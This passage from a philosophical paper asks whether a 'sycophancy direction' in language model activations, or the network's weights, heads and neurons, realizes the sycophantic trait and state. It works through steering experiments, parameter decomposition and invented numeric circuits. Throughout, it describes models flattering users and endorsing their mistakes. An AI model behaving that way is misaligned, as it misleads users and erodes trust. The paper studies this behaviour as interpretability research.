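| Character the model presents | yes | no, unless the character is the running model |

On a strict reading, the same-bearer condition fails. The activation vector has the component but doesn't flatter anyone. The model has the trait even when it is idle and there are no activation vectors.

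The character is the strangest candidate for the system that has both properties. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from its usual identity, it generated text in which the speaker was an economist born in São Paulo. If that economist is a flatterer, he is one in the way that Hamlet is indecisive, and Hamlet's indecision doesn't depend on the state of any actor's brain. The economist also has no layer 32 in which a direction could be found. One can avoid this problem by saying that the character is the model running in a certain way, but then the running model is the system that has both properties.

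Flat theorists can relax the condition somewhat. Endicott notes that Shoemaker's 2007 version allows the two bearers to be different objects as long as they coincide, as some philosophers think a statue and its clay do. This might cover a character and a running model, but not a running model and one of its activation vectors, because the vector takes up only a small fraction of the machine's memory.

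A different way to relax it is to give the whole run a single number, such as its average component along v at layer 32. This has a precedent, since Chen and colleagues averaged over the tokens of an answer when they extracted persona vectors. The run then has the average, and the run also contains the flattery, so the bearers match. But an average throws away information that later layers may use. Suppose that a later layer responds only to the amount by which a component exceeds 3, and consider three answers of four tokens each:

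| Components along v | Average | Total response of the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 |

The component has the same average in all three answers, but it pushes the model toward flattery by different amounts. The average is a reliable summary only if later layers respond roughly in proportion to the component, or if the component hardly varies from token to token.

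The average also can't explain some of the flattery, because it isn't settled until the model has produced the last token. Wilson and Craver consider a form of realization that suits this case, in which a thing's having one property over an interval realizes its having another over the same interval. The run's average could then realize the run's being flattering, but it couldn't have caused the model to write "What a brilliant question" at the start.

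The average is a sum divided by the number of tokens, so it is an aggregate, like the mass of a pile of sand. The run has its average because its stages have their components. This is dimensioned realization, with the stages as parts. The flat theorist can therefore assign the trait and the average to a single bearer, but only by relying on a dimensioned account of the average.

I think it is better to keep the component as a property of the running model and say that it realizes a state rather than the trait. An irritable person gets angry easily, and she is irritable even when she is calm. Anger is a state, and irritability is a tendency to enter it. Similarly, a model may be in a sycophantic state at a given moment, meaning that it is ready to agree with the user whatever she says, and the trait is its tendency to enter that state. The running model is in the state at the same moment as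 it has the large component, so both properties can belong to it. The component does not realize the trait, because it is absent when the model is idle. Whatever realizes the trait must still be there then, as the weights are.

### Wilson's separation of bearers from systems

The search for a single bearer may be a mistake. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, argued that most philosophers of mind had assumed both that a realizer is sufficient for what it realizes and that it consists entirely of internal physical states of the individual that has the realized property. Wilson held that in many cases nothing meets both conditions, because whatever is sufficient for the property includes something outside the individual.

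His alternative distinguishes the bearer of a property from the system in which the property is realized. If a person has a blood pressure of 120/80, she is the bearer and her circulatory system is the system. The state of her heart and arteries is the core realizer, and the state of the whole circulatory system is the total realizer. Her hair colour belongs to her but not to the system, so it isn't part of the total realizer. Oxygen in the air isn't a state of the system either, so it counts only as a background condition.

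In a language model, the component along v is a plausible core realizer of the sycophantic state. The total realizer would include the rest of the activations and the later layers that act on them. Electricity and cooling would be background conditions. Whether the weights are also background is a substantive question, because the flat account looks much simpler if they are and the component alone can be said to realize the state.

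Wilson argues against moving as much as one likes into the background. If that were allowed, a single neuron's firing could realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given the right surroundings. Similarly, a component of 2 along v leads to flattery with one set of later layers and might lead to answers in French with another. If the weights count as background, the same property realizes sycophancy in one network and a language preference in the other. It seems more accurate to say that the component realizes neither by itself, and that the weights are part of what realizes the state.

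He also argued that some realizers extend beyond the bearer, which he called wide realization. An organism's fitness, for example, is its propensity to survive and reproduce, and two physically identical organisms can differ in fitness if they live in different places. In more extreme cases, even the core lies partly outside the bearer. Someone who withdraws money from a bank by signing a slip does so partly by means of the pen, the paper and the banking system.

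A single act of flattery looks wide in this sense. Whether "You're quite right" is flattery depends on what the user believes and whether she is right, and neither is a state of the model. But sycophancy as a trait seems less like fitness. If one copy of a model serves experts who are rarely wrong and another serves beginners who often are, the second will endorse more errors. Most people would still call the two equally sycophantic, since either would agree with a mistaken user.

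System prompts make it harder to say whether two copies of a model share a trait. If one operator instructs its copy to be blunt, the copies will behave differently toward the same user even though their weights are identical. The copies still share the trait if we ascribe it to the weights and treat the prompt as part of the circumstances, but not if we ascribe it to the assistant that customers talk to, which includes the prompt. People commonly talk in both ways.

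On Wilson's view, then, the failure of the strict same-bearer condition is less alarming. It was never plausible that an activation vector flatters people, just as it isn't plausible that an artery has a blood pressure of 120/80 in the sense that a patient does. But his view doesn't support the flat account, because it drops the same-bearer requirement that makes the account flat. It also depends heavily on what counts as a system. Wilson later wondered whether a predator and its prey make up an individual except in an extended sense, and the same doubt applies to a model and its user.

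### Whether the powers match

The flat account also requires the component to give the system the powers that define the sycophantic state, such as the power to endorse a false claim or to withdraw a correct answer when the user objects. These powers seem at first to have little in common with the most direct effect of a large component, which is to change the dot products that later layers compute.

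Kim's version of the flat view allows for this difference. To play a role, a property needs the right causes and effects, but the effects can be several steps away. For example, the firing of C-fibres leads to wincing, even though the fibres themselves don't wince. If being in the sycophantic state means having some property that users' opinions tend to cause and that in turn causes agreement, a large component along v can play that role.

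Steering experiments are therefore more useful to the flat theorist than to a defender of dimensioned realization. They show that the component causes flattery, which is part of the role. They don't show the other part, that the user's opinion causes the component, because the researcher produces the component in these experiments. Showing that would require evidence that the component rises without intervention when a user says what she thinks. *Neural Transparency* reports a correlation between components and requests for a trait, which is a step in that direction.

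Shoemaker's version is more demanding. In the formulation that Polger and Shapiro quote, the realized property's "conditional powers" must be a subset of the realizer's. A conditional power is one that a thing has if it also has certain other properties. For example, a key's shape gives it the power to open a lock if the key is also rigid, but a wax key of the same shape won't open the lock.

A component of 2 along v gives a model the power to flatter only if the model has suitable later layers. Being in the sycophantic state gives it that power without this further condition, since a model whose later layers ignored v wouldn't be in that state. So the two properties, as described, give a model different powers.

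Holding the weights fixed isn't enough either. Let w = (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to v = (0.6, 0.8), and compare two activation vectors:

h = 2v − w = (2, 1)

h′ = 2v + 5w = (−2.8, 4.6)

Both h and h′ have a component of 2 along v. RMSNorm leaves h with a reading of 1.26, as before, but divides the longer h′ by about 3.81, which leaves a reading of 0.53. If a later layer acts on readings above 1, the model flatters the user in one case but not the other, even though the weights and the component along v are the same.

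A flat theorist can fix this problem by choosing a better property, the reading after normalization, which depends on the component's size relative to the whole vector. The reading equals 1.26 for h and 0.53 for h′. It is a more plausible realizer than the raw size, and it belongs more clearly to the vector as a whole because one can't calculate it from the component alone. But it still leaves out the later layers and whatever else in the vector affects them.

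One could add to the realizer until it is sufficient. It would then be the property of having this reading, with these weights and with the rest of the activations in a certain range. That property gives the system the powers of the sycophantic state and plainly belongs to the running model, so both of the flat view's conditions hold.

Baysan points out that if the laws of nature could have been different, even a complete physical state of an organism wouldn't strictly guarantee pain, so a sufficient realizer would have to include the property of living in a world with our laws. He also gives an example of how a sufficient condition can include too much. Throwing a rock guarantees that a window breaks, and so does throwing the rock together with a dog's barking on another continent, but the barking doesn't help explain why the window breaks. Similarly, a realizer that includes all of a model's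 weights includes many that are irrelevant, such as weights whose only use is to conjugate French verbs.

Sufficiency therefore requires a larger realizer than explanation calls for. The flat view has the same difficulty with C-fibres, which need a working nervous system around them, so the problem is not specific to directions, but it does limit what the argument establishes. The property that satisfies both flat conditions is a complicated property of the whole running network, and a large component along v is its most conspicuous ingredient. Anyone who calls that component alone a flat realizer of sycophancy is treating a core realizer as a total one.

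### Composition beneath the component

Gillett's main complaint about flat accounts is that they hide composition, because they name a property of the whole and leave out how the parts produce it. The size of a component does depend on the vector's coordinates. When h = (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v, its first coordinate contributes 1.2 and its second 0.8. These contributions add up like the masses of grains in a sand pile, but swapping the coordinates changes the total. The vector would then be (1, 2) and the size 2.2. The flat account leaves all of this out, along with which layers wrote the numbers.

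The objection shows that the flat account is incomplete, but Gillett wanted to show more than that. In a passage Endicott quotes, he called it "almost perversely profligate" to add a structural property to the sub-units of an ion channel. If the component were superfluous in the same way, the flat account would have no realizer.

This comparison counts against his view. A structural property such as COMBO restates the parts and their relations as a single property of the whole. In Wilson and Craver's example, being an organized collection of trigger, latch and bar is a property of a mousetrap, but it adds no information beyond the parts and their arrangement. The component along v, by contrast, is a single number that leaves out nearly everything about the coordinates. The vector (2, 1) shares that number with (−0.4, 2.8) and infinitely many other vectors.

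Researchers also explain flattery by citing this component, not by listing coordinates. Gillett's own standard is whether scientific explanations mention a property, and the component meets it. An explanation of how the network produces the component would still be useful, but it would explain the flat realizer instead of replacing it.

### Whether the property is gerrymandered

Philosophers call a property gerrymandered if someone put it together to suit a purpose and the things that have it share nothing important. The sycophancy direction may seem to define such a property, because researchers could have subtracted the averages of any two groups of answers and named the result, and every vector has a component of some size along every direction.

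Similar worries apply to flat accounts in general. Towl's unpublished manuscript *The Subset View of Realization* lists projectibility and spurious kinds among five problems for the subset view. A property is projectible if finding it in some cases gives us reason to expect the same effects in new cases. For example, being green is projectible for emeralds, but being either an emerald or a Tuesday isn't projectible for anything.

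The flat theorist can test whether a property is projectible, and if it is, how researchers came to notice it doesn't matter. The component along v can pass this test. The direction comes from one set of questions, and researchers can check whether it predicts and changes answers to others. An arbitrary direction should do much worse. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison with random directions supports this for a related case, the tendency to answer "I don't know".

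But passing doesn't make v unique. Vectors that point in rather different directions sometimes have similar effects on a trait, and each defines its own projectible property. This is less of a problem for the flat account than for an account on which directions are parts, because one thing can have many overlapping properties that predict the same behaviour. A person's height, shoe size and arm length all predict whether she can reach a shelf, but it would be odd to say that she has three parts for reaching it. Still, a flat theorist who calls the component along v *the* realizer of the sycophantic state claims more than the evidence supports. The realizer may be a broader property, such as lying anywhere in a certain region of the activation space, and a large component along v may be one sign of it.

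### Whether the dispute is verbal

As worded, Gillett's 2002 definition appears to allow a property of the whole system to be a dimensioned realizer. If it does, premise 1 is false. The argument's conclusion would still stand, since it doesn't depend on premise 1, but it would no longer be an alternative to Gillett's account, because the same case would count as both flat and dimensioned.

A referee suggested to Endicott that Gillett's account was meant to absorb the flat view in this way. Endicott found this hard to reconcile with Gillett's rejection of structural properties, which flat theorists rely on. Gillett also said in 2002 that the standard flat account "makes no room" for chains of realizers that run through distinct individuals, so he saw a conflict between the two. But a flat view that excludes realizers in parts is compatible with a broader view that admits them in both parts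 and wholes, provided that the flat theorist stops claiming to describe every case.

Whether to call the component a flat realizer or a one-member case of dimensioned realization is partly a matter of terminology. Polger and Shapiro, who accept only concrete things as realizers, would instead call the running machine the realizer of sycophancy and say that the component helps explain how the machine plays that role.

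What one means by "realization" doesn't affect whether the component belongs to the running model or to a short-lived part of it. Under any of these meanings, the component doesn't confer the power to flatter without the help of particular weights.

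## The network's own parts, and an account that uses both relations

The sycophancy direction v affects a model's behaviour through weights that belong to neurons, attention heads and layers. These are much easier to count as parts of a network than directions are, so a dimensioned account of sycophancy could start from them instead of from v.

### Neurons, heads, layers and stages

A neuron in a feed-forward layer consists of one entry of the longer vector that the layer computes, the weights that produce that entry from the stream, and the weights that write its effect back. Unlike the residual stream, a layer's neurons can't be rotated without changing what the model does, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along the axes (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same vector has coordinates (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns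 into (0, 0). The network's own computation therefore determines how the layer divides into neurons. A neuron's weights also occupy their own memory cells, even while the model is idle, and a researcher can delete them without changing other neurons' weights.

The usual complaint about neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Goodfire, adds that heads and whole layers don't always correspond to single interpretable computations either. This makes neurons, heads and layers awkward to use in explanations, but they can still be parts of the network, just as a tongue is part of the body even though it helps with both speaking and swallowing.

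Heads are about as well defined as neurons. Each head separately compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from an earlier one, and this comparison determines how much weight the earlier position gets. But a job can be spread over several heads. In the second layer of a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in the layer did the same to a lesser degree. A single piece of the query weights, spanning all the heads, was responsible. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

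A layer contains its heads or neurons, so transitivity and supplementation both hold in the ordinary way. But a layer contributes to almost everything a model does, so citing layer 32 of Qwen 3 32B wouldn't explain why the model flatters people any more than why it speaks French.

The stages of a run are also candidates for parts. A computer normally processes all the positions of a prompt at once, layer by layer, and then generates the answer one token at a time, so the answer's positions follow one another in time but the prompt's mostly don't. Each stage affects later ones through attention, which makes the run an organized whole and not just a sum. Stages are a good way to divide an episode of flattery, but they don't suit a trait that the model has even when idle.

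### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for pieces of the network that match its behaviour better than neurons and heads do. All of a network's weights, written out in one long list, form a single vector with no obvious division into parts. The method splits this vector into parameter components that add up to it.

For example, let W be a weight matrix with rows (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8). It is the sum of two rank-one matrices, each with one direction for reading and one for writing. The first takes the dot product of its input with (0.6, 0.8) and multiplies (1, 1) by the result. The second takes the dot product with (1, 0) and multiplies (1, −1) by the result. For the input (2, 1), both dot products are 2, so the matrices write (2, 2) and (2, −2). These add up to (4, 0), which equals W's output.

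We could also split W by columns, so that one term reads the first coordinate and writes (1.6, −0.4), and the other reads the second coordinate and writes (0.8, 0.8). W alone gives no reason to prefer either split, but its inputs may. If the layer only ever receives multiples of (0, 1) and of (−0.8, 0.6), the original split needs only one term for each input, because the input is at right angles to the direction that the other term reads. The column split needs both terms for multiples of (−0.8, 0.6), which is a reason to prefer the original split.

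*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* requires the components to sum to the network's weights, to be as few as possible on any one input, and to be simple, which means involving few matrices and having low rank. If a set of components meets these requirements, the paper counts them as the network's mechanisms. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Split each weight matrix into many rank-one terms, possibly more than it has rows or columns, so that the terms can handle features in superposition.
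2. Train a second network to estimate how important each term is for each token, from 0 (removable without changing the output) to 1 (indispensable).
3. Remove the unimportant terms, wholly or partly and in random combinations, and penalize any change in the output.
4. Penalize importance itself, so that as few terms as possible count as important.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the earliest version, which used components as large as the whole network and so required a lot of compute. The paper also assumed that mechanisms combine by adding their weights, and reported that this approximately held in the networks it studied.

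Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most damaging way to remove terms that are supposed to be unimportant. If two terms cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so neither is unimportant. Without a test like this, one could also invent a separate term for every text in the training data, call it the only important one for that text, and reproduce the network's outputs perfectly while learning nothing about how the network works.

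### How well the components fit

The test case was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 terms available for its 24 weight matrices, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. All the terms together predicted text almost as well as the model itself, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. Keeping only the important terms raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the method. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training.

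The deliberate attacks did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output's probabilities diverged from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 when the search for harmful removals ran for 20 steps and 25.3 when it ran for 160. Deleting every weight matrix gives a divergence of about 67. Many of the terms that the method had marked as unimportant therefore did matter. The result is far from complete robustness, though they argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

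Bushnaq and colleagues' best evidence that the terms are not arbitrary comes from varying how many were available. As they varied the supply from half to four times the original, the number of terms active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate a layer using a dictionary of features, used more features whenever the dictionary grew. However, two runs could produce the same number of terms without producing the same terms. Some terms also seemed to combine two unrelated computations. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits can be merged into eight rank-one terms without increasing the number of important terms. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty on terms that are important too often, though they aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice.

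Scaling up has brought out further disagreements about what makes a set of components the right one. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each term to a feature that it reads from or writes to the activations. They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen 3 8B. For a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, a language model picked the odd one out of five examples 62% of the time with their terms. With terms from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai also left out the requirement that unimportant terms be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects.

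A researcher can nevertheless change one of these terms much as a mechanic changes a piston. Bushnaq and colleagues found a term that was active at the start of emoticons and replaced its writing direction, so that the model tended to complete them as surprised faces. Conventional retraining on 947 examples produced this behavior with fewer side effects, and they acknowledge that they chose an easy case. Unlike steering, though, the edit changes the stored network and remains in place when the model isn't running.

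It is less clear that a parameter component has a location. A rank-one term usually has non-zero entries throughout its matrix, so it occupies the same memory cells as the other terms. Sharing memory cells was the main reason to deny that 2v is a part of the machine. Anyone who excludes directions for this reason should also exclude most parameter components, at least as spatial parts, but need not exclude neurons or heads.

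### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Researchers are interested in parameter decomposition partly because they are dissatisfied with methods that decompose activations, such as sparse autoencoders. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) criticizes these methods for not providing a canonical way to factor the model itself. The argument is that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there.

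Critics also argue that activation-based methods can find structure in the data instead of the model. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers, x and y, that happen to lie on a complicated curve, and processes the two numbers as if they were unrelated. Its activations will still trace out a curve, and a good enough analysis will find it, even though the curve comes from the inputs and the network doesn't use it.

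Activations can also contain by-products of a computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. Then only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters to the rest of the network. But as x varies, the activations follow a bent path through the whole space. An autoencoder would represent this path with many directions, and perhaps none of them would be the one that matters. These directions might still look meaningful, because each would respond to a certain range of x.

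The same suspicion applies to the sycophancy direction, because a difference of averages may include differences in length or tone that the model doesn't use.

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that researchers can tell these cases apart by experiment. If changing the component along v changes how much the model flatters people, the direction isn't merely a pattern in the data. This is a good reply to the example of the curve, but it doesn't help much in identifying the exact direction that later layers use, because steering along a nearby direction will also have an effect.

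Another reply is that one can't understand a network from its weights alone. The weights of a program that sorts inputs into A and B don't show what A and B are, and the same weights might be safe for one set of inputs and dangerous for another. Parameter decomposition also depends on data. In the example with W, the more economical split depended on the inputs, and with different inputs it might have been the column split. Cao and colleagues deliberately rely on activations because they think the weights leave too many options open. They also show that transcoders are a special case of their formulation.

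The criticism applies to methods that analyze one layer's activations in isolation, but it doesn't show that only weights have a natural division. The better methods for dividing either weights or activations account for how the rest of the network uses the information.

### One network, several decompositions

Looking for one correct division of the network may be a mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", which they quote from Sharkey and colleagues. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these levels as the true one. An activity that counts as simple at one level, such as a nerve cell's firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers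 should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

The observation about levels is convincing, but it does not fully support the conclusion. A body divides into organs and also into cells, and both divisions describe its real structure. If a network likewise divides into layers, heads and neurons, then it has several correct decompositions rather than none. Dimensioned realization requires no more than this. It is also transitive, so it can hold at several levels of the same network at once.

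Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, raise a harder problem, because they looked for rival explanations at the same level. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

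In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they enumerated every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit in terms of logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons whose activity matched each algorithm's steps. A match required that changing the neurons have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

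Larger networks generally had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also say that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one.

Some of this variety has a harmless explanation. A circuit that would be enough by itself needn't be what the whole network uses, just as a person can live with either kidney alone but normally uses both. Bushnaq and colleagues found a clear case in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where their model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six terms were enough to produce that prediction when everything else was off. But when an adversary chose how much of the other terms to restore, the probability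 fell below 0.0005. A graph built to withstand such attacks had 150 terms. Stricter tests like this would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits.

Cases in which different algorithms match the same network under intervention are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps people predict and control the network. They concede that large language models may behave differently from networks with a handful of neurons, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

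The rival algorithms pose only a limited problem for a dimensioned account, because they attribute different computations to the same neurons with the same weights. A defender can say that the neurons' properties realize the network's ability to compute XOR without deciding whether a given neuron represents "A without B". But Endicott's definition also requires the realizers to explain the realized property, and a list of millions of weights explains a trait badly. Neurons and heads are clearly parts, but they may not divide a trait's mechanism in a helpful way. Parameter components may divide it better, but the case for counting them as parts is weaker and their identity is less settled.

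### Endicott's three-place relation

One can accept this and still want a property of the whole system in the account. Endicott argues that the flat and dimensioned views answer different questions. The flat view says *what* a system has when it has a functional property, by describing the role that the property plays. The dimensioned view says *how* the system comes to have it, by describing its parts. He therefore combines them in one relation with three places:

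A property G realizes a functional property F when it plays the right causal role in a system s. It does so in virtue of properties P₁ to Pₙ of the parts of s.

In a diamond, F is hardness, G is the lattice structure of the whole, and the Ps are the properties that let individual carbon atoms bond in that arrangement. Endicott also describes a computer that processes an argument of the form "A or B". Its structure of logic gates plays that role, and it has that structure because of what its individual circuits can do. The parts' properties determine G, and G determines F. The parts' properties and G don't compete, because G determines F directly and the parts' properties determine it indirectly, through G.

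The division of labour matches one Wilson and Craver noticed between philosophers of mind, who want to know what mental states are, and cognitive scientists, who want to know step by step how brains produce them. In a passage Endicott quotes, Wilson and Craver say that a deep incompatibility between the two groups' notions of realization would be "a sort of intellectual disaster". Endicott claims only that these two functionalist theories are consistent and help each other. He doesn't claim that all flat and dimensioned theories fit together, and he isn't convinced that causal roles are the best way to say what a property is.

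### Sycophancy as a worked case

To apply the relation, we need to distinguish the sycophantic state from the sycophantic trait. The state is a readiness to agree with the user at a given moment, and the trait is the tendency to enter that state. The following circuit is an invented example that leaves out normalization.

Suppose the stream at some position starts as the token's vector, (0.5, 0). A head that attends to the user's stated opinion adds (1.5, 0.5), and a neuron adds (0, 0.5), for a total of (2, 1). The components of these three vectors along v = (0.6, 0.8) are 0.3, 1.3 and 0.4, which add up to 2. A neuron in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with (1, 0.5), subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 0.5, which raises the scores of tokens that express agreement. If the user hasn't stated an opinion, the head adds nothing, the stream is (0.5, 0.5), and its component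 along v is 0.7. The later neuron's dot product is then 0.75, which is below its threshold of 2, so it outputs 0.

| | Diamond | Sycophantic state | Sycophancy as a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized property | hardness | readiness to agree now | tendency to become ready to agree |
| Role-playing property | lattice structure | large component along v | disposition to have a large component along v when users state opinions, and to agree as a result |
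| System | diamond | running model | model, running or idle |
| Parts | carbon atoms | memory cells that hold the stream, and the later neuron | the head and both neurons |
| Properties of the parts | bonds and positions | values in the cells and the later neuron's weights | weights |

The head writes to the stream before the state exists, so by Gillett's distinction between composition and causation, its writing causes the state and does not help to realize it. The pair of values in the stream is present at the same time as the state, as are the weights that make the later neuron respond to those values. The head's weights can help to realize the trait, however, because a model that would become sycophantic if a user stated an opinion has those weights even while it is idle. An account of the trait should therefore include both the parts that write along v and the parts that read it.

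The component along v isn't sufficient for the state without the later neuron, but realization can allow for this. Endicott mentions his earlier proposal that a realizer can be an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself sufficient but not necessary. He made the proposal for cases where the same realizer determines different properties under different base conditions. A component that leads to flattery with one set of weights and to answers in French with another is such a case. Endicott adds that the line between realizers and background conditions often depends on people's interests.

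The account doesn't need v to describe how one writer affects one reader. The head's output (1.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 1.75 with the direction that the later neuron reads, and this measures how strongly the head affects the neuron. Cao and colleagues rank the connections between weight components in a similar way, by multiplying this overlap by how strongly the two components act on the same tokens. Their score doesn't use any direction found by averaging answers. But 50 writers and 50 readers would have 2,500 overlaps, and if all the readers responded mainly to how far the stream extended along v, one number would summarize them.

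Experiments could test whether they do. If the component plays the role, it shouldn't matter which heads and neurons produced it. Researchers could produce components of the same size in different ways and check whether later layers respond alike. The invented circuit would fail this test for some vectors. The vector (−0.4, 2.8) also has a component of 2 along v, but its dot product with (1, 0.5) is only 1, so the later neuron doesn't activate. If the stream takes such values in practice, v only roughly identifies the property that plays the role, and the direction (1, 0.5) would identify it better.

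For simpler behaviours, researchers have begun to identify the things that the relation connects. In the sentence about the princess, Bushnaq and colleagues traced a pathway that seems to carry femaleness from "princess" to the next position. It runs through particular pieces of the first feed-forward layer and the last attention layer. Removing one piece, in the last attention layer's output, made "his" the model's top prediction. They caution that the pathway is far from a complete account. A persona trait depends on many tokens and many layers, so tracing one this way would be much harder.

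### Whether the account only joins two theories

Endicott's three-place relation can fail even when the flat and dimensioned relations both hold. This answers the obvious objection that Endicott has simply put "and" between the two views. Suppose a model has a large component along v, which is enough to make it ready to agree, and a group of neurons in its last layers that would make it ready to agree even without the component. The component and the properties of those neurons each realize this readiness, but the model doesn't have the component in virtue of those properties. Both separate relations therefore hold and the three-place relation fails, at least with those neurons as the parts.

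The combined account therefore implies that changing the relevant parts should change the trait by changing the component. If researchers disabled the head that attends to the user's opinion and then restored the component by hand, the flattery should return. If it didn't, the head would be affecting the flattery in some other way.

The objection is stronger against the phrase "in virtue of". Endicott complained that Gillett used this phrase without defining it, but Endicott's own relation uses it too. A natural remedy is to interpret the phrase using the condition Endicott proposed in 2016, that the parts' properties must mechanistically explain why the system has the property in question. On this reading of the three-place relation, the heads and neurons explain why the model has a large component, or is disposed to have one, and having it plays the role. This is informative only to the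 extent that somebody can give the explanation.

### Directions as non-spatial parts

A defender of a purely dimensioned account might count directions as parts without a location. The direction v would then be a part of the model, and being present to degree 2 would be one of v's properties. That property would help to realize sycophancy, so the account would not need a separate flat relation.

But this revision doesn't explain anything that the combined account leaves out. "The part v is present to degree 2" and "the model has a component of 2 along v" support the same predictions about steering, and the same heads and neurons produce the component in either case. Anyone who adopts the revision also has to explain what operation builds a model from its directions, and why only some directions are parts when every vector has a nonzero component along almost every direction. The combined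 account avoids these questions because it already counts the heads and neurons as parts and can treat the component as a property.

Parameter components have a better claim to be non-spatial parts. "The model" can mean a particular machine or the abstract network that people copy from one machine to another. An abstract network needn't have parts with locations, any more than a symphony does. Its weights also make it the network it is, and a definite operation, addition, builds them from their components. Researchers can even replace a component, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with the emoticons, which is close to the test that Fine uses for literal parts. But many sets of matrices add up to the same weights, so this argument needs a method that reliably picks out one set.

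The same reasoning doesn't apply to v. Copying the network to another machine copies its weights, and with them the disposition to produce activations that extend along v, but it doesn't copy any activations. If a parameter component turned out to write along v, that component could be a part of the abstract network, and the direction it writes in would be a property of the component.
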